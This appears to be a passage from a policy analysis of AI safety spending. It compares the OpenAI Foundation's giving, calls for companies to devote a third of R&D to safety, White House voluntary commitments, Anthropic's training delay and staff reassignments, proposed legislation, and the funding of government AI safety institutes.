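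A new foundation may also be unable to give away $8 billion a year well. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker that has funded AI safety for years, directed just over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and first passed $1 billion in a single year in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation has hired Jacob Trefethen, one of Coefficient Giving's managing directors, to lead its work on diseases. On this view, $1 billion is ambitious for a first year, but the foundation lacks a public target for later years, such as giving away 5% of its assets a year by 2028. I find this more convincing than the demand for 5% immediately, since a target would give outsiders a date on which to judge the foundation.

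The foundation could also reduce its exposure to a fall in OpenAI's value by selling some shares early and holding the cash. It would give up some growth and could still choose its grants carefully. But its board overlaps heavily with OpenAI's, and Bret Taylor chairs both. Directors who also run the company may be reluctant to make a large sale that could lower its share price.

### The call for one third

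Many researchers have asked for a much larger commitment. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. In October 2023, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had also asked leading developers for at least a third, and had asked governments to fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion.

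Bengio and colleagues described this share as comparable to spending on making AI more capable. It is a judgment about priorities more than an estimate of what the research would cost, so a developer can't use it to determine whether 25% would be too little or 40% too much. The share could still be useful as a simple standard that companies and the public remember.

For the example developer, a third of R&D would be $44 billion over five years, compared with $24.8 billion under its own promise. The first payment would be $3.3 billion instead of $0.5 billion. On the assumptions used earlier, the developer would gain about $29 billion by defaulting on the first day, more than twice as much as under the rising schedule. The gain would then fall every year, as it does with the level 18.8%, so the floor would be hard to adopt but easier to rely on afterwards.

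The phrase "safety and ethical use" is also broad. If the example developer can count alignment research, security and product monitoring, it already spends 25% of its R&D budget on safety in year one without any promise, and would need only another 8.3 percentage points to reach a third. If it can count only alignment research, it would have to increase that spending almost sevenfold.

No major developer appears to have committed to spending at least a third of its R&D budget on safety, or any other fixed minimum share. The closest commitment remains OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its 2023 compute, which came before both appeals. An estimated 6% of Anthropic's research compute goes to safety, which is less than a fifth of the proposed share, though compute is only part of a budget that also includes salaries and other costs.

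The main laws on advanced AI don't set a minimum for safety spending either. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies need to spend money to comply with these laws, but they can choose how much.

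### Two sets of promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. One commitment was to prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society. It had no minimum budget, so a company could cite almost any research programme as proof that it had complied.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, the files that thieves would need to copy a model, with 11 companies scoring zero.

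A low score may mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't publish what it did. Companies have some reason to keep their security work secret, so the zeros probably exaggerate how many neglected it. OpenAI's high score is also little evidence of whether it kept its compute pledge, which was not one of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose, in a form others can verify, how they keep their promises.

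The White House Accord of September 2026 is worded more weakly. Its signatories state what they "believe" and what companies "should" do, not what each company will do. Amodei (2026), whose company, Anthropic, signed the accord, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord "advocated" steps similar to Anthropic's own use of embedded evaluators. A future study could use the accord to score companies on whether they set up the controls, audits and board committees it describes, but not on their safety spending.

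### New promises since October 2026

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is the largest new promise, but its announced terms do not set aside any money for safety research. Amodei announced in his second essay on pacing, published on November 30, that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

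If each of those 100 people costs the company $1 million a year in salary and shares, the move is worth at least $100 million a year, before counting the compute they use. It probably also diverts some effort from making models more capable, because many of the first group came from training teams. But Anthropic can move these people back at any time. A staffing commitment would need to specify a minimum number of people, a period and what work counts, especially since much of the effort goes to computer security. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

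Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic decides whether this condition is met. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, though other news may have pushed the price up. Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026) reports that within hours OpenAI announced a similar step for its next flagship model.

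Amodei proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and measures to pace AI development. None sets a spending floor, but he would let the government block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This could work like a spending commitment with a severe penalty, because a developer that spent too little to meet the standard could not train or release its next model. It would also avoid forcing a company to fund useless work.

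Such a rule depends on a regulator being able to tell whether a model is safe enough. thezvi doubts that the proposed tests and audits would have enough force, and expects that a company could write a risk report that met the law but revealed little. Companies could game a spending floor too, but auditors can count money and compute before researchers agree on how to measure safety. A government could require both, using the floor to fund the research and the capability thresholds to stop companies from going ahead without results.

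Amodei also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies often become more interested in the practice. A published safety share could spread in the same way if researchers chose employers partly by comparing these shares. thezvi likes Amodei's request but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to please Anthropic. He also attributes the limits on embedded evaluators' access partly to companies' wish to protect their intellectual property.

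### Public institutes and help in kind

Governments pay for some of the outside expertise these proposals would need. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds safety research, grew out of a taskforce the British government started in 2023 with £100 million. The institute has since reported funding of about £66 million a year. Britain's 2025 spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets until March 2029, so the institute's parent department can plan several years ahead. But the department can also move money between programmes, and a new government could hold another review.

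Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller, with Congress allowing it up to about $10 million a year in recent appropriations. Each appropriation covers one budget year, so the centre can't count on the same amount the next year. The example developer spends 50 times that $10 million on safety in year one, before its promise raises the amount. If developers' safety budgets grew with their revenue while the institutes' budgets stayed level, developers could outbid the institutes for staff more easily every year, and the institutes would have more models to test.

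Companies have also promised help in kind. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, has pledged compute worth $50 million a year to UK research. The value of such a pledge depends on how Nvidia prices the compute. If Nvidia uses the market price and its own costs are 30% of that, the pledge costs it $15 million a year. Chips also become cheaper for the same performance, so a fixed dollar amount may buy more computing each year. Researchers could more easily plan around and check a pledge that specified the type of chip and the number of hours.

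In September 2026, OpenAI promised $1 billion for cyberdefence as it released its most capable model and faced scrutiny over the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the company will offer AI tools, training and technical help to operators of essential services, first in the United States and later elsewhere. The help could protect hospitals and power companies from attacks that use AI. But OpenAI sells AI tools, so part of the $1 billion may be free use of its own products, which could also win it customers.
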